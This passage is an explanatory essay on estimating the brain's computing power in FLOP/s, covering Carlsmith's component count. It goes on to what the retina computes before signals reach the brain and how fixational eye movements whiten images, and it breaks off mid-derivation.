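# The efficiency of neural computation and the limits of FLOP estimates of the brain

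## How is the brain's computing power expressed in FLOP/s?

To compare brains with digital computers, researchers usually estimate the brain's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the unit engineers use to rate supercomputers and AI chips. Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers have to convert brain activity into an equivalent number of operations. The most common method multiplies the number of connections in the brain by the number of signals that cross each connection per second and by the number of arithmetic operations a computer would use for each signal. Estimates made this way range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

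*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews these estimates and adds one that later writers have used. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and did the work for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people can do.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, which estimators usually round to 10¹¹. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends signals through a long fibre called the axon.

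At rest, the inside of the cell sits about 70 millivolts below the outside. If incoming signals reduce that difference to about 55 millivolts, channels in the cell's membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, which are the junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the tip of the axon then releases molecules into a gap about 20 nanometres wide, and these bind to the receiving cell and slightly raise or lower its voltage. Modellers summarise the expected size of this change in one number, the synapse's weight. Much of learning consists of changes in these weights.

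A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. A typical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so a single spike produces thousands of synaptic events. Most estimates count these events rather than spikes.

### What a FLOP is

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a form like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does in a second.

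A chip's speed in FLOP/s depends on how many bits it uses for each number, because it processes shorter numbers faster. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists peak rates for Nvidia's B200 chip that range from 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers to 1.8 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers, a 450-fold difference. Short numbers are probably the fair choice for comparisons with the brain. Carlsmith cites a measurement by Bartol and colleagues of at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

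### The standard component count

An estimate that multiplies the brain's parts by their activity and by an assumed number of FLOPs is a component count. Carlsmith's goes like this:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
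| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The number of synapses is calculated by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. It is uncertain partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death.

Carlsmith assumes a lower average firing rate than many of his predecessors, several of whom assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Electrodes do record such rates, but they tend to pick up the most active neurons. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Energy is a better guide, since every spike uses some. Lennie, in a 2003 energy budget that Carlsmith relies on, calculated that the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to underestimate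 the energy per spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. If Lennie were badly wrong and the true average were 10, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

Nobody can measure the remaining factor, the number of FLOPs per synaptic event. The low estimate of one FLOP comes from the simplest model of a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, and one addition is one FLOP. The high estimate of 100 also accounts for the way a spike's effect in a real synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for this time course, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave some "cushion". Half of the four orders of magnitude in the final range therefore comes from uncertainty about the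 number of events, and the other half from a judgement about how much arithmetic to count for each one.

The estimate must also include the computation needed to determine whether each neuron spikes and to model learning. For spiking, Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, which over 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His range for learning also goes up to 10¹⁷ but starts lower, because many of the changes involved are slow or rare. He does not add the three estimates together, because he thinks a total of about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ would be misleadingly precise given inputs he calls "made-up and arbitrary".

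He expects the other ways brain cells affect one another to add little to the estimate. These include hormone-like signals that diffuse through the tissue, electric fields, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. These mechanisms are mostly slower or less precisely aimed than synapses, or their role in the brain's work is less clear. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

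The rough agreement among many earlier counts is not strong evidence that they are correct. They differ mainly in their synapse numbers and firing rates, and they all assume that synaptic events are the right thing to count, so an error in that assumption would undermine all of them.

### What the figure claims

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum that would work. They don't imply that the brain performs FLOPs, and Carlsmith says they don't depend on the brain working that way.

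His own analogy is a builder who wants to make a bridge out of bricks and wonders how many to buy. The only existing example is a steel bridge across the same river. By working out how many bricks it takes to do the job of that much steel, the builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but still not know whether 20,000 would do. If someone asked how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, there would be no good answer until they said what they wanted to know.

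*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum essay that starts from Carlsmith's count, likewise treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs. To show that 10¹⁵ is too low, a critic therefore has to show that the extra operations are necessary, not just that the brain does something complicated.

FLOP/s measure only arithmetic, but a machine also needs memory and a way to move data quickly. Carlsmith assumes it has enough of both. The experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and he suspects the selection favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. He also used other methods, to which he gave less weight. The main one is the functional estimate, which takes the computing power a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain.

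### The figure in 2026

To estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could run, Shiller follows Carlsmith and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the human benchmark. Carlsmith offered that figure as an amount of computing power that is probably big enough, but Shiller divides the available computing power by it. If a human-like mind could run on a hundredth of the benchmark, the same chips would support a hundred times as many such minds. Shiller recognizes that this conversion is loose and also tries much smaller benchmarks, down to about 10¹² FLOP/s.

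Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates how much machine computation a civilisation could power and expresses the answer in brains. Sharma's brain runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and serves as a yardstick with no claim that so much silicon would reproduce a mind. How much computation a brain does, Sharma writes, is a question with "no canonical answer". The two ranges don't quite mesh. Sharma says that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives 10¹⁵, the bottom of the range; in Carlsmith's count the same procedure gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Higher assumed firing rates in the older literature probably explain the gap. Sharma also expects glia and slow chemical signals to help push the total up by orders of magnitude, where Carlsmith expects them to make little difference. (Numbers in this field get bent in transit, too. Sharma credits each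 synapse with 4.7 distinguishable states, citing Bartol and colleagues, but their figure was 4.7 bits, which is about 26 states.)

Other writers compare the brain with artificial networks by size instead of FLOP/s. *Hostages* (2026) sets the brain's 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 20 watts beside artificial networks with 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that people often liken to synapses. It calls the comparison crude. Comparing sizes also doesn't show how fast either system computes.

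### Events, simulation cost and task cost

Much of the argument over these figures comes from running together three different quantities.

The physical events in brain tissue include 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, based on Carlsmith's inputs, and a great deal of chemistry. Counting these events does not give a number of FLOPs.

The number of operations a digital computer needs to reproduce the behaviour of a piece of tissue depends on how detailed the simulation is. In a 2008 study of brain emulation that Carlsmith reviews, Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons as populations, 10¹⁸ for one with individual spiking neurons and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. These estimates for the same brain span 28 orders of magnitude. The number of operations also depends on when the program updates the synapses. A simulation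 that updates every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, while one that computes only when a spike arrives performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for the same neural activity.

Task cost is the number of operations a digital computer needs to do the same job by any method. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper might take two minutes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the component count gives about 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the brain's work in that time, while a computer needs one. Counting components also overestimates the computing power of machines, since simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor would take far more arithmetic than the calculator itself performs. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), lists this tendency to overestimate engineered computers among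 the reasons the brain's true requirement might be lower than 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Running a good enough simulation of the brain is one way to do a task the brain does, so the minimum FLOP/s needed for the task can't be higher than the FLOP/s needed for the simulation, and may be much lower. Carlsmith's range estimates the FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain at the coarsest level of detail he thinks would preserve what it can do, and he uses this as evidence about the FLOP/s needed for the brain's tasks. The gap between the two probably varies from task to task, and long multiplication is an extreme case. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs them with close to maximum efficiency. For those tasks, the brain would be a good guide to the minimum FLOP/s needed.

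### The objection that the count is too low

One objection to component counts is that they omit places where biology does useful work. This objection combines two claims that have different consequences.

One claim is that eyes, ears and other organs filter, select or compress signals before they reach the brain, so a count of the brain's synapses omits this processing. Another is that a single synaptic event, or the process that determines whether a single neuron fires, involves more computation than the few FLOPs assigned to it.

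Suppose the per-event claim is right, and each event requires ten times as many FLOPs as the count allows. A faithful copy of the brain on a machine with the estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then run ten times too slowly at everything, including work such as algebra that has nothing to do with the senses, because the error multiplies the whole total. But the range already allows for errors of that size. Its middle corresponds to roughly 10¹⁴ events per second at 10 FLOPs each, and at that event rate the total stays within the range's upper limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s until each event requires more than 1,000 FLOPs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once allowed 1,000 FLOPs per event, to cover interactions within dendrites, but his total reached 10¹⁹ FLOP/s because he also assumed 10¹⁶ events per second. Exceeding the range with a realistic event rate would require a more drastic change, such as using the neuron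 model that, scaled up to every cell, would put the brain near 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Extra work inside a cell matters, by Carlsmith's test, only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. Molecular machinery that only keeps a synapse's weight steady adds physical events but contributes little to the task. Counting every spike that arrives at a synapse can also overestimate the computation, because a spike may have no effect. Release of the chemical messenger is a matter of chance, with a probability below 0.1 at some release sites.

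The sensory claim adds computation done outside the brain and doesn't change the estimate for the brain itself. Carlsmith aimed to estimate only the brain's role in a task, so the omission is a matter of scope. But giving a machine 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a raw camera feed doesn't make for an equal comparison, because the machine must also do the processing that the eye does for the brain. This makes no difference for a task given as typed text, which requires no visual processing from the machine.

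Adding 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to the central estimate of 10¹⁵ for the whole brain would raise it by a tenth, which is too little to notice on a range this wide. Raising it tenfold would take another 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nine times the original figure. Hans Moravec's old estimate for the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, was 10⁹ calculations per second, a millionth of the central estimate for the brain.

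The sensory claim would be stronger if a machine had to process the eye's raw input. The retina has about 100 million light receptors but sends its results to the brain along only about a million fibres. A machine that skipped this step would have a hundred times as many input channels, and if its later processing grew in proportion, its visual workload would grow a hundredfold. Its designers could avoid that by computing the retina's filter first and passing on only the result, so the missing eye adds at most the computation needed to run that filter.

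## What does the retina compute before a signal reaches the brain?

The retina has about 20 kinds of output cell, and each kind covers the whole visual field and filters the image differently. Some respond roughly in proportion to the light at one spot, while others respond only when something moves against its background or comes closer. How much computation the retina saves the brain therefore depends on which cells a task relies on.

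### From receptor to optic nerve

The signal starts in the photoreceptors. Rods work in dim light, and cones work in daylight and provide colour vision. In both, light changes the voltage across the cell's membrane by a graded amount, without spikes, and this changes how much chemical messenger the cell releases onto bipolar cells. Some bipolar cells respond when the light gets brighter (ON cells) and others when it gets dimmer (OFF cells). Bipolar cells excite the ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, which fire spikes and whose fibres form the optic nerve.

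Two more classes of cell carry signals sideways across this route. Horizontal cells connect neighbouring photoreceptors and mostly inhibit them. Amacrine cells do something similar one stage later, among the bipolar and ganglion cells, and a few reach across the eye. Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, count at least 50 distinct cell types in these five classes.

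Each type of ganglion cell has its own circuit, repeated across the retina like a tile. Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, remark that evolution could have put the 20 circuits into 20 separate pairs of eyes. But photoreceptors make up more than 80% of the neurons in the retina, so sharing them among the circuits requires fewer neurons.

### How much the optic nerve carries

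In bright light, the eye has about six working photoreceptors for each optic-nerve fibre, because the rods contribute little and only about 6 million of the receptors are cones. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (2022) gives a ratio of a hundred photoreceptors per fibre, but this is not a compression ratio, because it counts the receptors used in daylight together with those used at night.

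Counting fibres also leaves out how much information each one carries. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured this by recording spikes from isolated guinea pig retinas while playing short films that mimicked the motion an animal normally sees. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times. Changes in a cell's firing over the course of a film could carry information about it, but differences between repeats of the same film are noise. Subtracting the noise leaves the cell's information rate, which averaged 6 to 13 bits per second depending on cell type.

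The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres, and Koch and colleagues estimated that it carries about 875,000 bits per second in total. The same average over a million human fibres gives roughly 9 million bits per second, about the speed of an early Ethernet connection. This extrapolates from an animal with a different mix of cells, but the mix can't change the result very much. The total would be 6 million if every human fibre behaved like the slowest guinea pig type, and 13 million if every one behaved like the fastest. A bigger weakness is that the sum treats each cell as independent, when neighbouring cells send partly the same information, so the nerve carries less than the total suggests.

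Koch and colleagues also worked out how much each cell could have carried at its firing rate. If p is the chance of a spike in a short time bin of length Δt, the capacity in bits per second is

C = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / Δt

A cell that fires four times a second has a 0.02 probability of firing in any 5-millisecond bin, which gives it a capacity of about 28 bits per second. The guinea pig cells used around 30% of their capacity and lost most of the rest to noise.

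More recent data from living animals give a similar rate per cell. In *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (2023), the median rate was 7.5 bits per second in awake mice and 6.2 in isolated mouse retinas. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018), in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, found that brighter surroundings raise the firing of ganglion cells generally and let them carry more information.

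*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) recounts an estimate by Zheng and Meister that each cone conveys about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second for all 6 million cones. Dividing that by the retina's output of 9 million bits per second suggests that the retina reduces the flow of data by a factor of nearly 200. Some of this reduction discards information, but some only removes repetition, because neighbouring cones usually receive almost the same light and the input total counts that light again for every cone.

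### Light adaptation and centre-surround filtering

Gollisch and Meister estimate that the light around us varies by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, while a neuron's firing rate covers only about two. The retina therefore becomes less sensitive as the average light level rises, roughly in inverse proportion. For example, if white paper reflects ten times as much light as the ink on it, the two might send 10,000 and 1,000 units of light to the eye in sunshine, and 100 and 10 under a lamp. Once the retina has divided by the average, the page produces the same response in both lights. As a result, ganglion cells respond to how reflective things are, largely regardless of how brightly they are lit.

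The retina starts adjusting its sensitivity to the light level in the photoreceptors and finishes before any ganglion cell fires. It has to happen this early because in starlight, a single photon absorbed by one of thousands of rods can make a ganglion cell spike. In *Flexible Neural Hardware Supports Dynamic Computations in Retina*, Rivlin-Etzion, Grimes and Rieke (2018) calculate that at the same sensitivity, a light delivering just one photon per rod per second would require about 1,000 spikes per second.

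The other standard operation is subtraction. A ganglion cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual field where light changes the cell's response. In many ganglion cells, the centre of this patch and the surround have opposite effects, so light in the centre of an ON cell's field excites the cell, while light in the ring around it inhibits the cell. The subtraction starts with the horizontal cells, which subtract the average output of the surrounding cones from each cone's signal (*High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast*, 2021).

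Modellers usually describe the result as a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one:

w(r) = A₁ exp(−r²/2σ₁²) − A₂ exp(−r²/2σ₂²), with σ₂ greater than σ₁

Here r is the distance from the middle of the receptive field, and w is the weight given to light at that distance. A₁ and A₂ set the strength of the centre and the surround, and σ₁ and σ₂ set their widths. To predict the cell's response, you multiply the light at every point by its weight and add up the results. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version in which the bell curves can be elliptical and the centre and surround have separate time courses.

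A row of six pixels is enough to show what the subtraction does. Give each pixel a weight of 1 and each of its two neighbours a weight of −½, so that the output is the pixel minus the average of its neighbours:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Output | – | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | – |

The end pixels have only one neighbour, so they get no output. At the third pixel the output is 10 − (10 + 20)/2 = −5, and at the fourth it is 20 − (10 + 20)/2 = 5. The remaining pixels equal the average of their neighbours, so the output is nonzero only at the edge. A neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, but the retina has ON cells, which can carry the 5, and OFF cells, which can carry the −5.

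The filter also removes the overall brightness, so a row of 110, 110, 110, 120, 120, 120 would produce the same output. A surround slightly weaker than the centre would preserve some of the brightness.

In dim light, the surround weakens or disappears. So few photons arrive that adding the signals from neighbouring points, which averages out noise, is more useful than subtracting them.

Light adaptation and image sharpening require little circuitry. Gollisch and Meister point out that the horseshoe crab does both within its layer of photoreceptors, and they ask what the other 49 cell types in a vertebrate retina are for.

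### Circuits with a threshold before the sum

A difference of Gaussians can't describe some of the retina's circuits. In these circuits, each small signal has to pass a threshold, or loses its negative half, before the next cell adds it to the others. The result is very different from what it would be if the cell added the signals first.

Rods in near-darkness are the simplest case. A rod responds to one photon with a signal of about 1 millivolt, but every rod also continuously produces electrical noise. A rod bipolar cell collects signals from tens of rods, of which perhaps one has absorbed a photon. If it simply added the signals from 20 rods, each with noise of standard deviation 0.3 millivolts (a round number assumed for illustration), the combined noise would be about 1.3 millivolts, which is larger than the response to the photon.

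If each synapse blocks anything below 1.2 millivolts, only a quarter of the real photon signals get through, but noise from the 20 rods combined gets through only about once in 1,600 tries. A cell that added the rods' signals before applying a threshold, with the same rate of false alarms, would detect fewer than 1% of the photons instead of 25%.

The mouse retina does apply its threshold first. In the experiments that Gollisch and Meister review, the threshold removes an estimated 50% to 75% of single-photon signals and sits close to the level that gives the bipolar cell the best signal-to-noise ratio. Some noise still gets through because a rod's light-sensitive pigment occasionally activates by itself, producing a signal identical to that of a real photon.

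A second circuit picks out an object that moves against a moving background. The eye drifts and trembles even when we try to stare at one point, so the whole image is always moving across the retina. Movement at one place on the retina therefore doesn't show that anything in the world has moved.

The circuit first needs a signal for motion of any kind. When a fine pattern of light and dark bars shifts by one bar, half the points brighten by one unit and half dim by one unit, so the changes sum to zero over the receptive field. If each bipolar cell passes on only increases, nothing cancels, and the ganglion cell receives a pulse of excitation whichever way the bars moved. The same happens with other patterns, so the pulse marks when the image moved but carries no information about its content.

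The object-motion cell receives such pulses from the centre of its receptive field. Amacrine cells collect the same kind of pulse from a broad region around the centre and inhibit the object-motion cell. When the eye moves, the pulses from centre and surround coincide, so the inhibition blocks the excitation and the cell stays silent. An insect crawling over a leaf produces pulses at other times, which the inhibition does not block. According to Roska and Meister, cells of this kind in the mouse remain completely silent during image motion caused by the animal's own walking, but fire when a small target moves against a still background.

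The third circuit detects approach. One type of mouse ganglion cell is excited wherever a point gets darker and inhibited wherever one gets brighter. When a dark object moves sideways, its leading edge darkens the points ahead while its trailing edge exposes the brighter background, so excitation and inhibition cancel. When the object comes closer, its image grows, so all its edges darken new points and nothing opposes the excitation. The cell still fires if the whole scene slowly brightens at the same time, apparently because gradual brightening is too weak to pass the inhibitory path's threshold. A plain sum of the light could not distinguish these cases. Roska and Meister know of no counterpart for approaching bright objects.

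Other circuits partly make up for the delay in the cones' response. Cones take tens of milliseconds to respond, and a well-served tennis ball travels about 2 metres in that time. In the salamander retina, the wave of ganglion cell activity still keeps level with a moving object if its size and speed are like those of the insects the salamander eats. If the object turns sharply, the wave briefly continues in the original direction before it catches up.

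Gollisch and Meister reserve the word "computation" for circuits like these. On their definition, a later neuron must be able to get the answer to a specific question by taking a weighted sum of the circuit's outputs. A purely linear filter doesn't qualify, because the later neuron could have taken a suitable weighted sum of the photoreceptors directly. This definition is too strict for counting operations, since a machine that runs a linear filter has to perform the multiplications. But the distinction does matter if the machine's first step is already a weighted sum of pixels. It can then fold a centre-surround filter into those weights, while a threshold that comes before the sum is an extra step.

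A copy of these circuits would also need some memory of recent visual input. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues describe mouse cells that add up light linearly when it is dim and nonlinearly when it is brighter. Direction-selective cells fire for motion in one direction and hardly at all for motion in the opposite direction. The same researchers describe some whose preferred direction reversed after a few minutes of repetitive stimulation.

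### Is the retina an efficient code?

Efficient coding is the main theory of why the retina filters as it does. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons should use few spikes for predictable input and more for surprising input. Natural scenes are very predictable, because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. Spikes use energy and the optic nerve has limited capacity, so sending this redundant information would waste both.

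In 1982 Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs connected this idea to the receptive field. They proposed that the cell uses the light in the surround to predict the light at the centre, and transmits the prediction error. In the row of pixels, the prediction for each pixel is the average of its two neighbours, and the output is zero wherever that prediction is correct.

Atick and Redlich, in papers from the early 1990s, derived the best filter from the statistics of natural images. Most of the power in such images is at low spatial frequencies, meaning broad and gradual changes of brightness, and it falls roughly as 1/f² as the frequency f rises. A filter multiplies the power at each frequency by the square of its gain. If the gain grows in proportion to f, the output power is f² × 1/f² = 1 at every frequency, which removes the predictable structure. This is whitening. (Small eye movements may already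 do some of it.)

At high frequencies the signal is weaker than the noise, and more gain would mostly amplify noise, so the best gain rises with frequency and then falls, as it does in a difference of Gaussians. In dim light the noise exceeds the signal at lower frequencies too, and the best filter becomes an average, which is consistent with the fading surrounds of real cells. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* (2023) lists the spacing of ganglion cells and the ratio of ON to OFF types among the theory's other successes.

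Until recently, though, most tests used still pictures or artificial patterns. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, also simulated the eye's jumps. They projected photographs onto pieces of retina from three marmosets, which are small monkeys, and moved the photographs along paths taken from recordings of marmosets' eye movements. They then compared the four most common types of ganglion cell, which are the ON and OFF versions of parasol and midget cells. Parasol cells have large receptive fields and respond quickly, while midget cells have small receptive fields and serve fine detail.

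If the retina removes redundancy, neighbouring cells should be much less correlated than the patches of image they cover. This was true of OFF midget cells, but the firing of ON parasol cells was almost as correlated as the image, and OFF parasol and ON midget cells were in between. In nearby pairs of ON parasol cells, more than 20% of the information in a single cell could be redundant. When the screen showed artificial flicker instead, redundancy was low in all four types, which may be why earlier work missed the redundancy.

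Karamanlis and colleagues found that the most correlated cells were also the most reliable, so the brain had the least need to average out their noise. This is evidence against one possible defense of efficient coding, that some repetition is worth having because it lets the brain average out noise. They traced the correlations to the same step that makes the motion circuits work, in which signals lose their negative half before the cell sums them. When the eye lands on a region full of edges, many parasol cells fire together whatever the exact pattern, even ON and OFF cells, which prefer opposite changes in light. The team found much the same in mice.

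In the Bernstein Network's *Jointly active when it matters* (2025), Gollisch suggests that cells firing together could help the brain tell contrast and movement apart from unimportant changes, such as a cloud passing in front of the sun. Nobody has shown that the brain uses joint firing this way. Karamanlis and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the code is efficient across several cell types, with the parasol cells' repetition compensating for noise in the midget cells.

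Vystrčilová and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, fitted difference-of-Gaussians models to the filters of 172 marmoset cells. They found that surrounds were stronger when the screen showed natural films instead of random flicker, as the theory predicts, but only the filters of ON parasol cells did much whitening. This is odd given the earlier result, because the cells whose filters whiten best are the ones whose spikes stay most correlated, while OFF midget cells, whose spikes are well decorrelated, have filters that barely whiten. The likely explanation is that a linear filter describes both cell types poorly. If so, much of the classical evidence for efficient coding is weaker than it looks, because it rests on the shape of that filter.

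The results from awake mice also cast doubt on the claim that the retina uses spikes sparingly. Koch and colleagues had argued that many slow fibres are more efficient than a few fast ones, because each spike carries more information when spikes are rare. Isolated mouse retinas fit this well, at 2.3 bits per spike. In awake mice, the average cell fired 34 times a second and each spike carried only about 0.3 bits. By Koch and colleagues' formula, a cell firing that often could carry about 130 bits per second, so the 7.5 bits per second in awake mice is around 6% of capacity.

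There is less evidence from people, but it is more favourable to efficient coding. Dryden (2020), writing for Washington University in St. Louis, describes recordings from human retinas in which the types of ganglion cell that carry most of our visual signals compressed information efficiently. Efficient coding seems to describe some ganglion cells well but to be incomplete as an account of the whole retina.

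### From salamanders and mice to people

Most of the circuits above come from salamanders and mice, but the primate retina is just as intricate as that of other mammals. *In vivo chromatic and spatial tuning of foveolar retinal ganglion cells* (2022) puts the number of ganglion cell classes in macaques at more than 20. Gollisch and Meister describe the old view that cleverer animals have simple eyes and leave the processing to the brain as a "persistent myth".

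There is now good evidence for thresholds in dim light in primates, including humans. In *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila (2017) describe a clean, thresholded signal in primate ON parasol cells and a noisy, linear one in OFF parasol cells. In *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) then tested whether human vision has the same threshold.

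One study used two tasks, spotting a dim flash in darkness and saying which of two dim flashes is brighter. In a linear system, spotting the flash is always easier because brighter flashes vary more in how many photons they deliver. A threshold can discard the signals from the first few photons, after which each additional photon increases the response. All five human observers needed a smaller difference in light to tell two flashes apart than to spot one in the dark, and the responses of ON parasol cells showed the same pattern. The best-fitting model of the retina required at least two single-photon signals to coincide within a pool of about 2,000 rods. To match the human observers, the model also needed a second threshold somewhere in the brain.

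The benefit of this threshold differs slightly from the gain at the mouse's first synapse. ON parasol cells detected a flash about as well as OFF parasol cells, even though they discard more photons. They were much better at comparing two flashes, where they came close to the physical limit.

The evidence for these motion circuits in primates is mostly indirect. Roska and Meister's catalogue of cell types matches the mouse's object-motion cell with the macaque's broad thorny cell, and the mouse's approach detector with the macaque's OFF smooth cell. The macaque entry for direction-selective cells that respond to both ON and OFF changes has a question mark. Cells with matching shapes may also have different functions. But marmoset parasol cells do have the main ingredient of these circuits, since they sum signals whose negative half has already been removed.

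In the fovea, the small central region with the sharpest vision, a single cone contacts a single midget bipolar cell, which contacts a single midget ganglion cell. Because only one cone drives the centre of the receptive field, there are no signals to pool there, so the circuits for dim light, object motion and approach can't work. Gollisch and Meister acknowledge this for the central degree of vision. Roska and Meister class these midget cells as close to "pixel sensors".

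*What and Where* (2022) estimates that midget cells outnumber parasol cells by as much as 30 to 1 near the human fovea. In the periphery, the two types are nearly equal in number. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* (2025) mapped a piece of human fovea in which three types made up about 96% of the ganglion cells. The map suggests that the fovea has about 12 pathways in all, compared with roughly 40 in a mouse retina.

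Direct recordings from the fovea are rare because the tissue is fragile. Most primate recordings come from the periphery, often 30 to 70 degrees from the fovea, and the marmoset tissue that Karamanlis and colleagues used came from 7 to 10 millimetres away. So nobody can yet say whether the redundancy they found exists in central vision, or exactly how linear foveal cells are. Findings differ even in the periphery, where Roska and Meister describe midget cells as mostly linear, but Karamanlis and colleagues found that many discard negative signals before adding their inputs.

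A person reading a page or recognising a face looks straight at it, and so relies heavily on retinal cells that seem to do little beyond light adaptation and a local subtraction. The retina does far more of the computation when a mouse notices a hawk. Most visual tasks used to compare people with machines are more like reading than like noticing a hawk.

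## How do eye movements filter what we see?

The eyes never stay completely still, so even an unchanging scene produces changing light at the photoreceptors. Retinal neurons respond much more strongly to changes than to steady light, so the way the eye moves affects how strongly different parts of the scene drive the optic nerve. Eye movements also determine which small part of the scene falls on the fovea.

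### Saccades, microsaccades and drift

People make two or three saccades a second, each lasting some tens of milliseconds. Between saccades the eye drifts slowly. This fixational drift resembles Brownian motion, the random movement of a speck of dust in water. Very small saccades, called microsaccades, interrupt the drift about every 250 milliseconds, according to *Ocular drift shakes the stationary view on pattern vision* (2025). Rucci, Ahissar and Burr (2018), in *Temporal Coding of Visual Space*, see no sharp distinction between microsaccades and larger saccades, since people use both to centre their gaze on whatever they want to examine.

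Drift is so small that vision researchers measure it in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree, but it moves the image across tens of receptors in the fovea. Its average speed is about one degree per second, and we would immediately notice an object moving that fast in front of a still eye.

When experimenters cancel all motion of the image on the retina, the picture tends to fade. Many researchers concluded that small eye movements only refresh the neurons, and kept treating the eye as a camera that takes one still picture per fixation. This was easy to believe because many classic measurements of receptive fields came from anaesthetised animals or isolated retinas, which don't drift.

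### How drift whitens an image

Suppose the eye drifts by one arcminute while looking at a pattern of stripes. If the pattern has one cycle of light and dark per degree, it shifts by a sixtieth of a cycle, and the brightness at any receptor changes by at most about 10% of the pattern's amplitude. At ten cycles per degree, it shifts by a sixth of a cycle, and the brightness can change by up to 100% of the amplitude. The same drift therefore makes the fine stripes flicker about ten times as much, which is about a hundred times the power. In natural images, patterns at ten cycles per degree have about a hundredth of the power of patterns at one cycle per degree. The two effects cancel, so coarse and fine patterns flicker about equally.

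The Brownian model makes this exact. Let the brightness of the stripes vary as cos(kx), where x is position and k is the spatial frequency. If the eye has moved by ξ(t) at time t, a receptor at x receives cos(k(x + ξ(t))). For Brownian motion with diffusion constant D, the eye's displacement along any one direction after a time τ has variance 2Dτ. Averaging over all the displacements the eye might have made, the correlation between the receptor's input now and its input a time τ later is

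exp(−Dk²τ)

The correlation fades faster for fine stripes, because a smaller movement is enough to put the receptor under a different stripe. A Fourier transform turns this correlation into the power at each flicker frequency ω:

G(k, ω) = 2Dk² / ((Dk²)² + ω²)

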